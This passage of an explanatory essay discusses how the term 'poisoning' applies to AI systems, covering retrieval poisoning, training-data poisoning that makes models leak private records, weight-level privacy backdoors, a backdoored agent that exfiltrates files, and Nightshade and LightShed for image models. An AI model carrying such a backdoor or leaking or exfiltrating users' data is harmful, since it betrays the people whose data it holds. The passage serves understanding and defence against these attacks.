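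Supporters of the wider definition can point out that in both cases the garage put a false statement where an AI system would trust it, and may not have known or cared whether a model would be trained on the page or only read it. The first defence in both cases is to check where documents come from. For decades, network engineers have also used "cache poisoning" to mean planting false addresses in the records a computer consults, which involves no training.

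The boundary is also less firm than it appears in the glossary. A developer may later train on conversations and documents that a model read in use, so a page planted to poison retrieval can end up affecting the weights. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for planted documents in a retrieval system, although they classify it as indirect prompt injection. They cite research in which one such document was enough to control a system's answers to certain questions.

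Avoiding the word "poisoning" for retrieved documents therefore seems unrealistic, since even the main source of the narrow definition uses it that way. Naming what was altered solves most of the problem. The insurer can work out where to look from "training-data poisoning", "retrieval poisoning" or "memory poisoning", but not from "poisoning" alone.

### Poisoning a model to obtain data

Poisoning normally damages integrity, but an attacker can also use it to obtain secrets. NIST lists backdoor poisoning of generative systems under both integrity violations and privacy compromises. A backdoor might make the insurer's chatbot reveal customers' files to anyone who types the trigger.

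*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can poison training data to make the trained model reveal more about other people's records. For example, the attacker can make membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data, easier by adding copies of that record with the wrong label.

Suppose the record is a photograph of a dog, and the attacker adds eight copies labelled "cat" to the training data. If the original isn't there, the model learns only the wrong label and becomes confident that the photograph shows a cat. The model is noticeably less confident if it also trains on the original with its correct label. Without the poison, the model would probably recognise the dog in either case, so its answer would reveal little about whether the original was in the training data.

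On a standard collection of small images, the attack without poisoning identified 7% of the records that had been in the training data, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. Adding eight poisoned copies per record, which made up less than 0.1% of the data, raised this to 59%. In a test on a language model, 64 poisoned sentences reduced the guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from about 9,000 to about 230.

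This result is a concern for organisations that pool encrypted data to train a shared model, because any member could contribute poisoned records and then query the finished model.

Later researchers made such attacks more practical. In *Teach LLMs to Phish* (2024), Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues inserted a few dozen harmless-looking sentences into a language model's training data, which taught the model to memorise personal details, such as credit card numbers, that appeared later in training. The researchers then recovered those details in at least 10% of attempts, and in up to half under some conditions. They needed only a vague idea of what the victims' data looked like.

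Feng and Tramèr used model poisoning for the same purpose in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). They altered the weights of a pre-trained model so that, when a victim fine-tuned it, individual training examples left a recoverable imprint in the weights. If the insurer downloaded such a model and trained it on customers' letters, the attacker could later reconstruct some of those letters. Searching the insurer's data for poison would not reveal the attack, because that data would be clean.

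The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could also let an attacker copy files from the user's computer, because the agent runs any script the attacker chooses. An incident that began with poisoned web pages could therefore end in exfiltration, and an investigator who started from the missing files might never look at the training data.

### Nightshade and the word "attacker"

Some people poison training data to protect their own work. *Nightshade* (2024), by Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago, describes their free program of the same name for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their pictures. The program might slightly change a painting of a dog so that people still see a dog, but an image model trained on it learns features of something else, such as a cat. If a developer trains a model on enough of these pictures with the caption "dog", the model starts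 to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL generates for a single prompt. Even an enormous training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject, so the altered pictures compete only with those. The damage also spreads to related prompts, for example from "dog" to "puppy".

By NIST's definition this is targeted data poisoning, and its creators call it an attack in their paper. The developer's threat model has the image generator as the asset and the artist as the attacker, while in the artist's, the asset is the artist's work and the attacker is a company that copies it after being asked not to. The technique is the same in both, so "attacker" here can only mean the party that a given threat model is written against. A model provider that gives altered answers to suspected distillers is in much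 the same position as the artist.

The artist has a good argument for rejecting the label. Nightshade doesn't break into anything, and it only has an effect if the developer chooses to take the picture. But the artist can't control who is harmed. The person who asks for a dog and gets a cat may be a paying customer who has never copied anyone's work, and a researcher who collected the pictures with permission could end up with a damaged model. Vassilev and colleagues add that malicious people could do harm with poisoning tools made for artists. A company could, for instance, use one to make image models draw a competitor's products badly.

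Developers can also counter poisoning by artists. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built LightShed, a program that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade more than 99% of the time and could remove much of the alteration. They describe it as a way of "defeating" copyright protections, although the same kind of cleaning is called a defence when a bank removes poisoned examples from its fraud data.
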